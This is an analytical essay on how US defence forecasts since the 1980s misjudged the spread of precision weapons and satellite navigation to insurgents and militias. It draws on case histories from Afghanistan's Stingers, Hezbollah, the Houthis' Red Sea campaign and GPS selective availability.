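# How defense technology forecasts misjudged diffusion to individuals and nonstate actors

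## What these forecasts were and how to judge them

Since the 1980s, government bodies and the institutes that work for them, most of them American, have forecast what precision weapons, computer networks, satellites and mobile phones would do to military power. They wanted to know which weapons to buy, what rivals would soon be able to do and how long a technical lead would last. Many of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

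In January 1988 *Discriminate Deterrence*, the report of the US Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, recommended technologies for fighting insurgents and terrorists in poorer countries. These included computer systems that would let "us and our friends" store and sort enormous amounts of data about insurgent organisations, robotic reconnaissance vehicles that could watch large areas day and night, and networks of sensors to follow enemy movements. The chapter on these conflicts treats insurgents as people for governments to track or, where they are fighting Communist regimes, for Washington to train and supply. By the mid-2010s insurgents had sensors of their own. A fighter in Syria or Iraq could own a phone with a camera, a satellite positioning receiver and an internet connection, and some armed groups flew shop-bought drones over government positions.

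The commissioners discussed the "worldwide diffusion" of advanced weapons and expected many smaller countries to build sizable arsenals. The spread they described in that passage was from large states to smaller ones.

### Who writes the forecasts, and for whom

An official assessment is any forecast that a government body writes, or that a commission or institute writes for a government body. Each kind of author has its own readers.

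The Pentagon's best-known source of forecasts was the Office of Net Assessment. Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger agreed to create it in 1973 to give the secretary of defense independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). Andrew Marshall directed it until 2015. Its studies looked 20 to 30 years ahead (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the office in March 2025 and restored it that October with a smaller budget. Other Pentagon offices made forecasts while also promoting a cause. Donald Rumsfeld set up the Office of Force Transformation in 2001 to advocate remaking the armed forces around new technology, and the Pentagon dissolved it five years later.

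A blue-ribbon commission is a temporary panel of eminent people, many of them former officials. The 1988 commission had 13 members, including Kissinger and another former national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Urged to Revise Security Plans for Future*. One co-chairman, Fred Iklé, was the undersecretary of defense for policy. The members worked for fifteen months and all signed the conclusions of their 69-page report, which they addressed to the secretary of defense and the president's national security adviser. Such panels can range more widely than staff studies do. *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, criticized Pentagon studies for usually projecting a future much like the present with better technology, and credited the commissioners with a broader view.

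Advisory boards are standing bodies of scientists, executives and retired officers who answer a department's questions. The Defense Science Board was for decades the most important in the Pentagon. In January 2026 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced that the board would merge with the newer Defense Innovation Board (War Department, 2026). The department has since made 33 appointments to the combined board. The U.S. Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board remains separate and gained 14 members in July 2026.

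The National Intelligence Council writes joint analysis for the US intelligence agencies. Its public *Global Trends* series appeared every four years from 1997 and gave policymakers early in each administration a view of the next two decades. *Global Trends 2040* was the seventh edition. In August 2025 the council's parent office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), abolished the group that produced the series and rejected its draft 2025 edition, which ODNI claimed pushed a political agenda.

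Research institutes do much of the remaining work under contract. The oldest and largest is RAND, a nonprofit corporation that began in 1946 as an Air Force project. The government's weapons laboratories also sponsor forecasts, including one by Davis and Nacht (2018) in *Strategic Latency*, a collection from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The collection's title page carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the government's. Congress had its own source of forecasts, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1974 until a new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995.

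Some people worked for more than one of these bodies. Marshall chaired a working group for the 1988 commission, and Albert Wohlstetter, who co-chaired the commission, had made his name at RAND. So when two assessments agree, they may not be fully independent.

A study's audience and mandate also limit what its author examines. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and member of the 1988 commission, observed in his *Comments to accompany* the report that foreign policy, diplomacy and international economic relationships lay largely outside its charge. An office whose task was to compare American and Soviet forces had little reason to ask what a guerrilla band might buy. Omitting the subject is a lesser failure than predicting it wrongly, but it is still a failure for a reader who took the study as a picture of future war.

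### Four questions to ask of each forecast

Diffusion means the spread of a technology, or of the ability to use it, beyond those who first had it. The definition includes ability because a group may acquire an ability without acquiring the original machine. A nonstate actor is an armed group, criminal organisation, company, volunteer network or individual that is not part of a government. This deliberately broad category includes both a satellite company that sells pictures to an army and the guerrillas that army is fighting, so diffusion to nonstate actors does not always work against states.

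Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Davis and Nacht's contributors use the related term strategic latency for a technology's potential to shift the military or economic balance of power. Dual use affects diffusion because a government can restrict missile sales far more easily than telephone sales.

Decisive advantage is a lead so large and lasting that rivals cannot resist it or catch up in time. A very large lead that lasts only two years may win a war without changing the balance of power much, and a permanent but minor lead may never matter.

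With these terms, we can judge whether a forecast was right or wrong about each of four things. The robotic reconnaissance aircraft in the 1988 report serves as an example.

1. Will the technology work? Can engineers build an unmanned aircraft that stays up long enough, and sees well enough, to watch a large area at night?
2. How much advantage will it give the leading state, and for how long? If the aircraft works, does it let the United States and its allies defeat insurgents, or only find more of them?
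3. Which other states will get it? Will the Soviet Union, China or a regional power build or buy something comparable?
4. Which groups and individuals will get it, and in what form? Will insurgents ever have eyes in the air, and will those be stolen military aircraft, aircraft from a sponsoring government or something from a shop?

The answers are largely independent. An engineer may correctly predict that a weapon will work but have no idea who will own it in twenty years. A strategist may foresee that China will match an American system but never consider that a militia might acquire it. An author who warns of terrorists with a new weapon may be wrong simply because the weapon does not work. Calling a whole forecast "prescient" or "blind" usually hides the fact that it was right on some questions and wrong on others.

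The words "in what form" matter because an armed group rarely obtains the system the forecaster had in mind. It may get an older model from a sponsor, a civilian product that does enough of the same job, or access to a public service that somebody else runs, such as satellite navigation. A forecaster could correctly predict that guerrillas will not operate reconnaissance satellites, yet fail to foresee that they will look at satellite pictures on a public website.

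### Owning, using and winning

Even if a technology spreads, its new owner may not be able to use it well, and using it well may not change the result of a conflict. The fall of France in 1940 is the standard illustration, and *We Can See Clearly Now* (Conetta 2006), a study for the Project on Defense Alternatives, gives the details.

France was well equipped. Between the wars it spent a larger share of its national product on defence than any other power. It had more tanks than Germany deployed in the west, and they were competitive in many respects. It also had more and better artillery. Many French fighters and bombers could match their German counterparts, but far fewer had reached operational units, because the factories were delivering aircraft faster than the air force could absorb them.

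Germany used similar equipment better than France did. German commanders combined armour, aircraft and radio under flexible command, while the French built their armoured divisions to support infantry and controlled their artillery centrally. This made an enormous difference on the battlefield, hardly any of which would have shown up in a count of equipment.

Germany had the technology and the skill to use it well, but still lost the war. The method that defeated France in weeks depended on surprise and speed, and German armoured columns could not sustain their independent momentum for more than several weeks. In the Soviet Union, distance, weather and a much larger population worked against them, and the Red Army developed its own version of the method.

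Adoption capacity is a user's ability to find the money and make the organisational changes needed to turn a technology into military power. The 1988 commissioners understood well how much this mattered for friendly governments. They wrote that canned rations and a way to make boot soles might do more for a poor country's army than advanced aircraft. An insurgent group has little money and no procurement bureaucracy. These limits rule out some technologies, but they also make cheap, ready-to-use ones easier for the group to take up than for a large army. Insurgents can often succeed by surviving and making the government's effort too hard to sustain, so a tool that would be trivial in a war between great powers may matter a good deal to them.

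This distinction affects how to read the more sceptical forecasts. Davis and Nacht are certain that new technologies will improve terrorists' capabilities by degrees, but think the improvement is unlikely to have truly strategic effects. They think only nuclear weapons could have such effects. Their claim is about outcomes, so it has to be tested against outcomes, and a count of terrorists' drones cannot refute it.

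### The thesis under test

The thesis is that official assessments since the 1980s tended to overrate how large and lasting an advantage new technology would give leading states, and to underrate how far it would spread to small groups and individuals. Either error can occur without the other. A state may lose its lead to another state without any armed group being involved, or militias may acquire a cheap version of a tool while the leading state's own version pulls further ahead.

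There is some reason to expect such a pattern. *The Futures Problem*, in War on the Rocks, argues that large organisations looking for certainty tend to fix on a single technology and miss how groups adapt to it. This explanation is plausible, but the thesis still has to be tested against cases, which could contradict it in several ways.

The strongest evidence against the claim that forecasters overlooked small groups would be official assessments that named such groups as likely users before the event and said roughly what they would use. One such document would be an exception. If there were many, and they had influential readers, the problem was what governments did with the forecasts. The claim that forecasters overestimated how long leading states would keep their lead is wrong wherever a state kept its lead for as long as they had predicted, or longer.

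A forecast that terrorists would get weapons they never got is also a misjudgment, because it overrated diffusion. In a chapter of the Livermore volume, C. Wes Spain examines two exaggerated fears, biological threats and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and argues that people and institutions have incentives to hype some threats and ignore others. If forecasts overrated diffusion about as often as they underrated it, we can conclude only that such forecasting is hard. And if independent scholars and journalists made the same mistakes at the same time, we can't explain those mistakes by something particular to official bodies.

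The choice of technologies can also predetermine the answer. Looking only at drones and mobile phones would confirm the thesis, because they are famous because they spread. A fair sample has to include technologies that armed groups have not acquired, such as stealth aircraft and nuclear weapons.

Hindsight can also distort judgments of these forecasts. Conetta's main argument is that once a war has proved a vision of warfare right, people think it should have been obvious and forget how reasonable the doubts were. Even most of the German general staff did not foresee what their own forces would do to France. The remedy is to ask what informed people could have known at the time, and dissenting documents help answer that question. In *Crack in the Foundation* (2003), H. R. McMaster, then an army lieutenant colonel, argued that it was unfounded to believe information technology would give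 American forces near-certain knowledge of the battlefield. The paper is dated 7 April 2003, two days before American troops took Baghdad and well before the Iraqi insurgency took hold, so a serving officer could see the flaw in this belief without the benefit of later events.

Forecasts also cover a limited period. The 1988 commissioners meant their strategy to guide planning for "at least twenty" years, so the earliest date to judge it is 2008, a year after the first iPhone went on sale. Insurgents' use of phones and small drones therefore falls partly outside what the commissioners set out to foresee, and contrasting their sensors with the insurgents' is somewhat unfair to them.

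Some authors decline to make predictions. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* states that its goal is not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040, and it opens with a line from Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis: "Intelligence does not claim infallibility for its prophecies." It would be unfair to grade a set of scenarios as a prediction, but it is fair to ask which possibilities it includes, how much space each receives and which it leaves out.

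A forecast can also turn out false because people heeded it. For example, officials may read that a weapon will spread and tighten export controls, which stops it from spreading. It is usually hard to establish whether this happened in a given case, and a forecaster's defenders can claim it too easily, so the argument needs evidence that somebody acted on the warning.

Finally, the public record is incomplete and probably not a random sample. The New York Times (2025) quoted the political scientist Eliot Cohen, who recalled that many of the Office of Net Assessment's products were highly classified and that some "went to only one or two consumers". A classified study may well have described insurgents with cheap sensors in 1990. The published assessments can show what governments told the public and most of their own officials, but they are much weaker evidence of what anyone inside those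 governments knew.

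## Precision-guided weapons

A precision-guided weapon is a munition that corrects its course towards a target after launch. An operator may steer it by radio, a seeker in its nose may home in on heat or reflected laser light, or a receiver may find its position using navigation satellites. An ordinary shell cannot correct its course after firing, so errors caused by the wind, the powder charge and the aim of the gun grow with distance.

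Gunners measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point inside which half the shots land. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013), a study for the Washington think tank CSBA, gives figures for a 155-millimetre howitzer firing at 30 kilometres. An ordinary shell has a CEP of 260 metres, which falls to 30 metres when a guidance kit is screwed into its nose. Both versions are lethal out to about 50 metres from where they burst.

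If the misses scatter evenly in every direction, in the bell-shaped pattern that statisticians call normal, the chance that a shell lands within a distance r of the aim point is

P = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

For the ordinary shell, r/CEP is 50/260 and P is about 2.5 percent, so the crew needs about 40 shells, on average, for each one that lands close enough to kill. For the guided shell, r/CEP is 50/30 and P is about 85 percent, so the average falls to 1.2 shells. A crew that wants to be 90 percent sure of at least one lethal hit must fire 90 ordinary shells or two guided ones. The gain is so large because the chance of hitting a small target rises with the square of the accuracy, so halving the CEP roughly quadruples the hits.

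The Army wanted the guidance kit to cost less than $3,000. With it, a crew also needs fewer trucks to bring up ammunition and does less damage to whatever surrounds the target. But these benefits depend on the crew knowing where the target is and on the target staying there. If the crew knows only the target's general location, a barrage can still hit it by covering the whole area, but two guided shells aimed at the wrong spot will miss.

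Guided weapons predate the forecasts about them. In September 1943 German aircraft sank the Italian battleship Roma with two guided glide bombs (Watts 2006, *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*). Between February 1972 and February 1973 the U.S. Air Force dropped nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia, and more than 5,100 were direct hits. The new idea of the late 1970s was to link such weapons to radars and computers, so that forces could find moving tanks far behind the front and strike them within minutes. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Assault Breaker programme to do this in 1978 and had shown by the end of 1982 that it was feasible. Soviet theorists called the combination a reconnaissance-strike complex. In 1984 their leading figure, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, wrote that such weapons would bring conventional arms closer in effect to weapons of mass destruction.

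### What the 1988 commission expected

The Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy reached much the same view. *Discriminate Deterrence* predicted that precision would let the United States use conventional weapons for "many of the missions once assigned to nuclear weapons". NATO had long planned to respond to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, as a last resort, by threatening nuclear war. The commissioners doubted that anyone would believe this threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal. They expected that after 2000, stealth aircraft, very accurate weapons and better means of finding targets would offer new ways to stop an invading army far from the front. The new munitions would replace many of the hundreds of thousands of unguided bombs otherwise needed.

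The forecasts were largely right on the first of the four questions, whether the technology would work. The Pentagon's 2001 Nuclear Posture Review included both nuclear and non-nuclear strike weapons in its plan for strategic forces.

They wrote that high technology "is not an American monopoly" and that the Soviet Union would increasingly match or overtake American weapons unless Washington spent more on research. They also expected the two superpowers to lose much of their control over who got advanced arms. India, Brazil, Egypt and the two Koreas were building arms industries, and many "lesser powers" would own short-range or even medium-range missiles. American intervention in regional wars would therefore become riskier. It would also require the most sophisticated American weapons, which the Soviet Union could then study.

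That is a good forecast of diffusion among states. Insurgents appear separately in the document, as people to track or supply. About 500,000 insurgents were fighting Soviet-supported regimes at the time, and the commissioners expected many of those Washington might support to be badly trained and to need help with intelligence, communications and tactics. They discussed which department should run the aid and how far it could remain unofficial, but not where the equipment might go afterwards.

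This gap was visible at the time. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been supplying Afghan fighters with Stinger anti-aircraft missiles since 1986. In October 1987, three months before the commissioners reported, American forces in the Persian Gulf found Stinger parts on an Iranian boat.

The commissioners foresaw small states with their own missiles, knew that governments armed guerrillas, and named Libya and the Palestine Liberation Organization as partners in Soviet ventures abroad. Together, these observations suggest that a regional power might give guided missiles to its own allied militia, but nobody on the commission made that connection in print.

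The physicist Charles Herzfeld chaired the technology working group of the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, which was pessimistic about the American lead. The group's report, *Technology for National Security* (October 1988), compared the two superpowers in 20 basic technologies. The Soviet Union led in none of them, but the United States was clearly widening its lead only in computers and software. Among weapons already in service, the United States had general superiority only in tactical air forces. The group concluded that the American edge in quality would "largely erode by the beginning of the next century" unless Washington changed how it developed weapons.

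The group then projected the balance in 2010. It compared 14 kinds of force and rated the Soviet Union more capable overall in nine, though it put question marks against two of those. It expected the United States to stay ahead mainly in bombers, cruise missiles and surface ships. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, so the projected balance never came about.

The official assessment by Herzfeld's working group badly underestimated how long the United States would stay ahead. The group made its forecast of a vanishing lead conditional on existing trends, and hardly any Western official foresaw the Soviet collapse. But a 1985 CIA study, which Watts cites, had already judged Soviet computing to be as much as a decade behind and unlikely to catch up. The working group's own table also showed a growing American lead in computers, the technology on which precision strike most depended.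 The group wanted defence science funding to rise to about 17 percent of the Pentagon's research and development budget, and its forecast supported that request.

Herzfeld's team listed insurgency, terrorism, paramilitary crime and sabotage among the contingencies for which American forces lacked suitable equipment. It pictured "highly advanced weaponry" in the hands of Third World adversaries, which it treated as a category separate from these small-group threats.

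### The Gulf War and the revolution in military affairs

Precision-guided weapons appeared to prove their effectiveness in the 1991 war against Iraq, though fewer than 8 percent of the munitions that aircraft used were guided. F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2 percent of the sorties and struck 40 percent of the strategic targets. An American review later found that a ton of guided munitions typically achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. However, American crews had almost no success destroying Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when they had just seen one launch a missile.

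William Perry published an influential assessment of the Gulf War in Foreign Affairs in autumn 1991. He had directed Pentagon research in the late 1970s, when the key programmes began, and became secretary of defense in 1994. He argued that the combination of sensors, precision weapons and the means to suppress air defences had given the United States a revolutionary advantage, and a more believable threat than a nuclear one in regional wars. He limited this claim to wars between armoured forces and excluded guerrilla wars. Watts quotes him in 1997 still describing the result of the Gulf War as an ability to win "quickly, decisively, and with remarkably few casualties".

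The Office of Net Assessment dealt more directly with how long such a lead would last. Its director, Andrew Marshall, had followed Soviet writing on the subject since the 1970s, and he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an officer on his staff, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich finished his assessment in July 1992 and later published it as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002). He concluded that they were right, and that a period of major change had begun that might take 10 to 20 years or longer. He compared it with the years between the world wars, when armies and navies worked out how to use tanks and aircraft carriers. Armed forces would have to invent new ways of fighting and reorganise themselves, as well as adopt new machines.

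The thesis that sensors, networks and precision weapons together were transforming war soon became known as the "revolution in military affairs." The phrase was also Soviet, and Air & Space Forces Magazine credits it to Ogarkov in 1982. Krepinevich explained that the office dropped "military-technical" because some readers thought the revolution was only about machines.

His forecast of the competition was specific enough to check. The United States had something near a monopoly and might extend it into the medium term. A long-term monopoly seemed to him impractical, because other industrial nations had, or could soon have, the necessary technologies. He sorted the likely competitors into three groups:

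- Germany and Japan had the money, skills and technology to compete at once if they chose. Russia, and France with an ally, might join them.
- A second group could begin to compete in a significant way after about ten years. It included Britain, China, India and Israel, and perhaps Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Ukraine.
- The remaining states could not compete in technology for twenty years. They would look for ways to cancel the leaders' advantages, and might use selected off-the-shelf technology to do it.

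Germany and Japan never tried to become competitors. China did become the chief competitor, but more slowly than the scheme implied. Krepinevich's forecast for the third group was much more accurate. He thought that the most formidable threat over the next 10 to 20 years might be a "streetfighter" state, a poor country with a hostile ideology and a willingness to absorb heavy losses. It would own cruise and ballistic missiles and some guided munitions, and use commercial communications satellites. It would try to keep American forces from using the sea and air, without trying to control either itself. It would place its forces among civilians, appeal to world opinion and, if invaded, hide cruise missiles in sanctuaries and fight on as an insurgency.

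This is a fairly accurate sketch of how Hezbollah and the Houthis have since fought, except that a government does all of it. Krepinevich expected low-intensity war to remain the most common kind and expected some advanced weapons to enter it. He knew of examples such as the attacks on Western troops in Lebanon in the early 1980s, but he introduced insurgency and terrorism as methods that a weaker state would choose against a stronger one. His three groups have no separate place for a movement that acquires such missiles and fights its own war with them.

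Marshall judged in 2002 that the assessment had "held up well over time", but its readers used only part of it. Watts, who had served two tours in the office, found that the Defense Department focused its analysis and war games in the 1990s mostly on a rival great power with its own long-range precision weapons and paid much less attention to the streetfighter. The forecast's users bear more blame for that neglect than its author does.

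Other analysts also doubted that the American lead would last. Hundley's *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (1999), a RAND study for DARPA, found that dominant powers had rarely started earlier military revolutions and that a country other than the inventor was often the first to exploit the new technology fully. CSBA's *Strategy for Staying Ahead* (1999), an essay in the Net Assessment files, argued that military dominance rarely lasts long and that America's probably would not either. These doubts had historical support, since Britain had invented the aircraft carrier and lost its lead in carriers to the United States and Japan within two decades. But Hundley, like Krepinevich, used the nation as his unit of analysis.

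The most useful dissent came from outside the Pentagon, in a Brookings paper of the late 1990s. *Beware the "RMA'nia!"* mocked a 1997 Air Force claim that by 2025 it would be able to find, track and target anything of consequence that moved on the earth's surface. Sensors might manage this with tanks and ships, but the paper argued that they would still struggle with fighters in a crowd or with anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles hidden in trucks and caves. In Mogadishu, between 1992 and 1994, American forces had spotted and hit only about 2 of the 60 mortars that fired on them. The paper also predicted that substate fighters and small states would be America's most likely opponents. A well-informed outsider could therefore see before 2000 that groups with portable missiles would reduce the American advantage in precision weapons, though the paper said little about what such missiles might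 do to a warship.

### A lead that outlasted the forecasts

Watts found in 2013 that long-range precision strike had spread among states far more slowly than people had forecast. In the early 1990s many American observers had assumed that it would proliferate quickly, and Marshall had speculated in 1993 that it might become the dominant way for major powers to fight. Two decades later the American military still had a virtual monopoly on it. In *Precision Strike*, a shorter version of the argument in The National Interest, Watts asked why it had not spread as fast as atomic weapons did after 1945, when the American monopoly lasted four years.

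Watts's finding depends on an unusual definition of long range. He calls a strike long-range if the attacker needs a network that can find a target and direct a weapon to it almost at once, regardless of how far the weapon flies. By this definition, an F-117 that bombed a Baghdad telephone exchange in 1991 made a short-range strike, because planners had known the building's location for months. A drone crew in Nevada that finds and kills a Taliban commander makes a long-range strike, even though the missile travels only a few miles.

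Watts gives two reasons for the slow spread. First, other countries had less need of the capability than the United States, which had commitments around the world and then spent a decade hunting individual terrorists. Britain and France could have built it but would not pay for it, and Russia had neither the money nor a pressing use for it. Second, a country can buy a guided bomb, but making sensors, satellites, radios and commanders work together against a moving target is very hard under fire. Krepinevich had predicted in 1992 that rivals would find the integration of networks the hardest thing to copy, and that an advantage resting on a single technology would probably not last.

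This evidence counts heavily against the first half of the thesis under test. Herzfeld's group, the 1992 assessment and the 1999 essay all expected the leading state to face serious competition sooner than it did, so any bias they had was towards alarm.

The monopoly has since ended. Russia fired long-range cruise missiles into Syria from ships in 2015, and since 2022 both sides in Ukraine have linked sensors to guided weapons on a large scale. China has built many more of the missiles that Watts counted in dozens. A reasonable estimate of the American lead is about 25 years, which is long by the standards Hundley and CSBA applied.

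The American lead in precision-guided weapons also did not give the United States a decisive advantage in the wars it actually fought. American special forces became very skilled at finding and killing Taliban commanders, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

### Guided missiles in the hands of armed groups

Armed groups acquired guided weapons that need no network. The Stinger is the clearest early case. One man aims it from his shoulder at an aircraft, waits for a tone indicating that the seeker has detected the engine's heat, and fires. The missile then guides itself to the target. The CIA sent more than 2,000 to the Afghan resistance from 1986, and Afghan fighters first shot down Soviet helicopters with them that September. Soviet pilots responded by flying higher and more often at night, which made them less effective against fighters on the ground. It is less clear whether the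 missiles helped to end the war, because the Soviet leadership was already planning to withdraw by the autumn of 1986, before the Stingers could have done much damage.

After the Soviet army left Afghanistan in 1989, the CIA tried to buy the Stinger missiles back. Congress provided about $65 million, and agents paid $100,000 or more for some of them, several times what they had cost new. By the mid-1990s around 600 were still missing. American officials feared that terrorists would use them on airliners. That did not happen with the Afghan Stingers, and Spain, in the Livermore volume, counts the shoulder-fired missile among the threats that governments exaggerated. The owners could not easily replace ageing batteries and could not make more missiles.

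In 1992, Krepinevich used the Stinger to argue that easy-to-use weapons, despite their advantages, give away America's superiority in skilled people. He suggested that the Pentagon might limit how "user friendly" its most advanced systems were, to preserve a barrier to entry. He then largely set the worry aside, because the systems that mattered most would depend on networks that a newcomer could not run. This reasoning was sound for competition among great powers, but an insurgent who wanted to bring down a helicopter had no use for a network, and ease of use was nearly all that mattered to him.

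On 14 July 2006, two days into its war with Israel, Hezbollah hit the Israeli corvette Hanit off Beirut with an anti-ship cruise missile, killing four sailors. A second missile sank a merchant ship nearby. Iran had supplied the weapon, a version of the Chinese-designed C-802. Israeli intelligence had not warned the navy that Hezbollah had such a missile, and the Hanit's crew had not switched on the defences that might have stopped it. The ship returned to port and later went back into service. Israel kept up its naval blockade, so the strike changed little in the war, but a militia had come close to sinking one of the region's best warships.

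The episode also reveals a lapse in Watts's otherwise careful review. In 2013 he predicted that short-range guided rockets, artillery, mortars and missiles would spread widely within a decade because they were cheap, easy to use and sold by many countries. He thought some would likely "eventually" reach organisations such as Hezbollah and al Qaeda. He was right about the spread, but such weapons had already reached Hezbollah seven years earlier.

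The largest test came in the Red Sea. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement backed by Iran, took the capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and have since ruled much of the country's north-west. In November 2023, citing Israel's war in Gaza, they began attacking merchant ships with cruise missiles, ballistic missiles, small boats and one-way attack drones. They were the first force to fire ballistic missiles at ships in combat. Ten years earlier, Watts had used a Chinese project to build such a missile as his example of the most demanding kind of precision strike.

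Most of the Houthis' missiles missed, and they never hit an American warship. Merchant ships were easier targets because they move slowly along known lanes and their transponders broadcast their position to anyone with a receiver. By the end of 2024 the Houthis had attacked more than 100 merchant vessels, sunk two and killed four sailors. They sank two more in July 2025, and the campaign had killed at least nine sailors by the time they signalled a halt that November, after a ceasefire in Gaza.

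The number of sinkings understates the effect. Shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa, and Egypt's income from the Suez Canal fell by about 60 percent in 2024, from roughly $10 billion to $4 billion. The American navy disclosed in January 2025 that it had fired nearly 400 munitions in 15 months of fighting in the area, including 120 SM-2 missiles, which cost about $2 million each, and 80 of the more expensive SM-6. Many of the drones they shot down cost tens of thousands of dollars or less. The price of an interceptor should also be set against the value of the ship it protects, so the popular comparison with the price of a drone is slightly misleading. The limited stock of interceptors is a better reason for concern, because the navy cannot replace them quickly. Watts had warned that the high cost of long-range munitions would keep inventories small even for rich countries.

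From March to May 2025, American aircraft and ships bombed the Houthis in a campaign that cost more than $1 billion. It ended with a truce in which the Houthis agreed to stop attacking American vessels, but they kept their missiles and continued to fire at Israel. They could not close the Bab el-Mandeb strait to a navy, but they achieved their purpose by making it too expensive for most shipping companies.

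The Houthis meet the definition of a nonstate actor because they are not part of Yemen's recognised government. But they tax millions of people and inherited much of an army, including its missile stocks. Their example shows what a rebel administration with a patron can do, but it is weak evidence of what a cell of ten people could do.

### Who makes the missiles

In each of these cases, a state supplied the weapon. The United States built the Stingers, gave them away and trained the men who used them. Iran provided Hezbollah's anti-ship missile, and Israeli officials said Iranian advisers had helped fire it.

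The Houthis display missiles under Yemeni names and assemble them in their own workshops. They can probably make some airframes and warheads themselves, but the components that are harder to make come from abroad. In January 2024 American sailors boarded a boat off Somalia and found Iranian-made parts for ballistic and cruise missiles, including guidance sections. Later that year the United Nations experts who monitor the arms embargo on Yemen concluded that the Houthis could not develop and produce their complex weapons without foreign help. In July 2025 Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis seized about 750 tons of Iranian munitions bound for the group.

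With a guidance kit, a sponsor can supply part of a weapon and leave the recipient to complete it. Since the late 2010s, Israel has accused Iran of helping Hezbollah convert large unguided rockets into accurate ones, on the same principle as the American artillery kit. The group needs only the small, expensive part from its sponsor and can store or build the bulky remainder. Smugglers can hide a crate of guidance sections much more easily than a missile.

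Armed groups working without state help have mostly made only unguided weapons, such as the early rockets that Hamas built in Gaza from steel pipe, fertiliser and sugar. Small drones aside, it is difficult to name a group that has built an accurate guided missile without a state's parts, designs or captured stocks. A forecaster in 1988 would have been right to expect that governments would remain the makers of such missiles. The mistake was to assume that only governments would fire them, when the United States was supplying them to fighters in Afghanistan.

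## Satellite navigation

Hezbollah and the Houthis got their best missiles from Iran, but many of those missiles steer partly by signals that anyone with a cheap receiver can use. The signals come from the Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of at least 24 American satellites, and from similar systems other governments have since built. The U.S. Department of Defense spent two decades and more than $10 billion on GPS, which became fully operational in 1995.

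Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts a coded signal, along with the time and its own orbit. A receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy until the two match. The size of the shift gives the signal's travel time, about 67 thousandths of a second from a satellite directly overhead, and multiplying that by the speed of light gives the distance. Three distances would fix a position if the receiver kept perfect time. It has only a cheap quartz clock, and an error of a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. But the clock error is the same for every satellite, so the receiver can treat it as one more unknown. For each satellite i,

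ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, x the receiver's position in three dimensions, sᵢ the satellite's known position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. Four satellites give four equations for the four unknowns. The expensive clocks therefore stay in orbit, and the user needs only a radio and a small computer.

A GPS receiver never transmits, so one more user adds no load to the system. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House science office, contrasted this with Geostar, an American company whose central station calculated each customer's position by exchanging signals with the customer's equipment. That design allowed the company to bill customers or cut them off. Geostar ran out of money in 1991. Its design would not have suited soldiers, who need to find their position without giving it away. Because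 the military wanted silent receivers, the operator of GPS cannot count its users or charge them for the open signal.

### Degrading the signal

GPS satellites broadcast a precise military code, which the Pentagon can encrypt, and a simpler code for everyone else. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan declared that civilian aircraft could use GPS.

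By then the Pentagon knew from tests in the 1970s that the simple code was accurate to 20 to 30 metres, though its designers had predicted no better than 100. It responded with selective availability, a deliberate error in the civilian signal. The satellites' clocks were randomly varied by tiny amounts, and their broadcasts slightly misstated their orbits. Military receivers had keys that let them remove both errors.

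The US National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study for Congress, reports that 95 percent of civilian positions were accurate to within 100 metres when the civilian signal was deliberately degraded. Without the degradation, the same share would have been accurate to within 30 metres, compared with 21 for the military. The policy therefore widened the gap between civilian and military accuracy from 9 metres to nearly 80.

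American forces could not always benefit from the gap between military and civilian accuracy. They went to the Persian Gulf in 1990 with too few military receivers and hastily ordered more than 10,000 commercial ones. The Pentagon then had to stop degrading the civilian signal, which improved accuracy for Iraq as well as for its own troops. It did so again for the 1994 intervention in Haiti.

### How differential correction defeated it

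Selective availability had a basic weakness, because every receiver that tracked a given satellite received the same false clock signal. Differential correction, a technique that civilian surveyors and navigators adopted, measures the error in one place and removes it in another:

1. An operator sets up a reference receiver at a point whose position surveyors have already measured precisely.
2. The receiver measures its distance to each satellite. Its computer also works out what the distance should be, from the known position and the satellite's broadcast orbit.
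3. The difference between the two figures is the error for that satellite. If its clock is wrong by 100 billionths of a second, for example, the measured distance is wrong by 30 metres.
4. The station broadcasts the corrections by radio and repeats them every few seconds, because the deliberate error keeps changing.
5. Any receiver in the area that is tracking the same satellites applies the corrections before it solves for its own position.

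This also removes most of the error that the atmosphere causes, so a corrected civilian receiver was more accurate than an uncorrected military one. Pace and colleagues put typical accuracy at 5 to 10 metres or better. The best commercial services came close to 1 metre, and they covered most of the populated world by 1995. Accuracy declines with distance from the reference station, partly because the effect of an error in a satellite's stated orbit varies with location. A network of stations can correct for that too.

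The U.S. Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army Corps of Engineers were all planning services that together would cover the whole country and correct an error that another part of the government was paying to insert.

### What the 1995 studies said about hostile use

Pentagon officials told the National Research Council's committee that an enemy would probably use the plain civilian signal, because differential correction took more effort and skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy any reference stations the enemy set up. The committee disagreed, arguing that a crew could install a station in less than an hour and broadcast in short, weak bursts that were hard to detect. It added that any enemy able to operate satellite-guided weapons could also build such a station or buy a commercial service.

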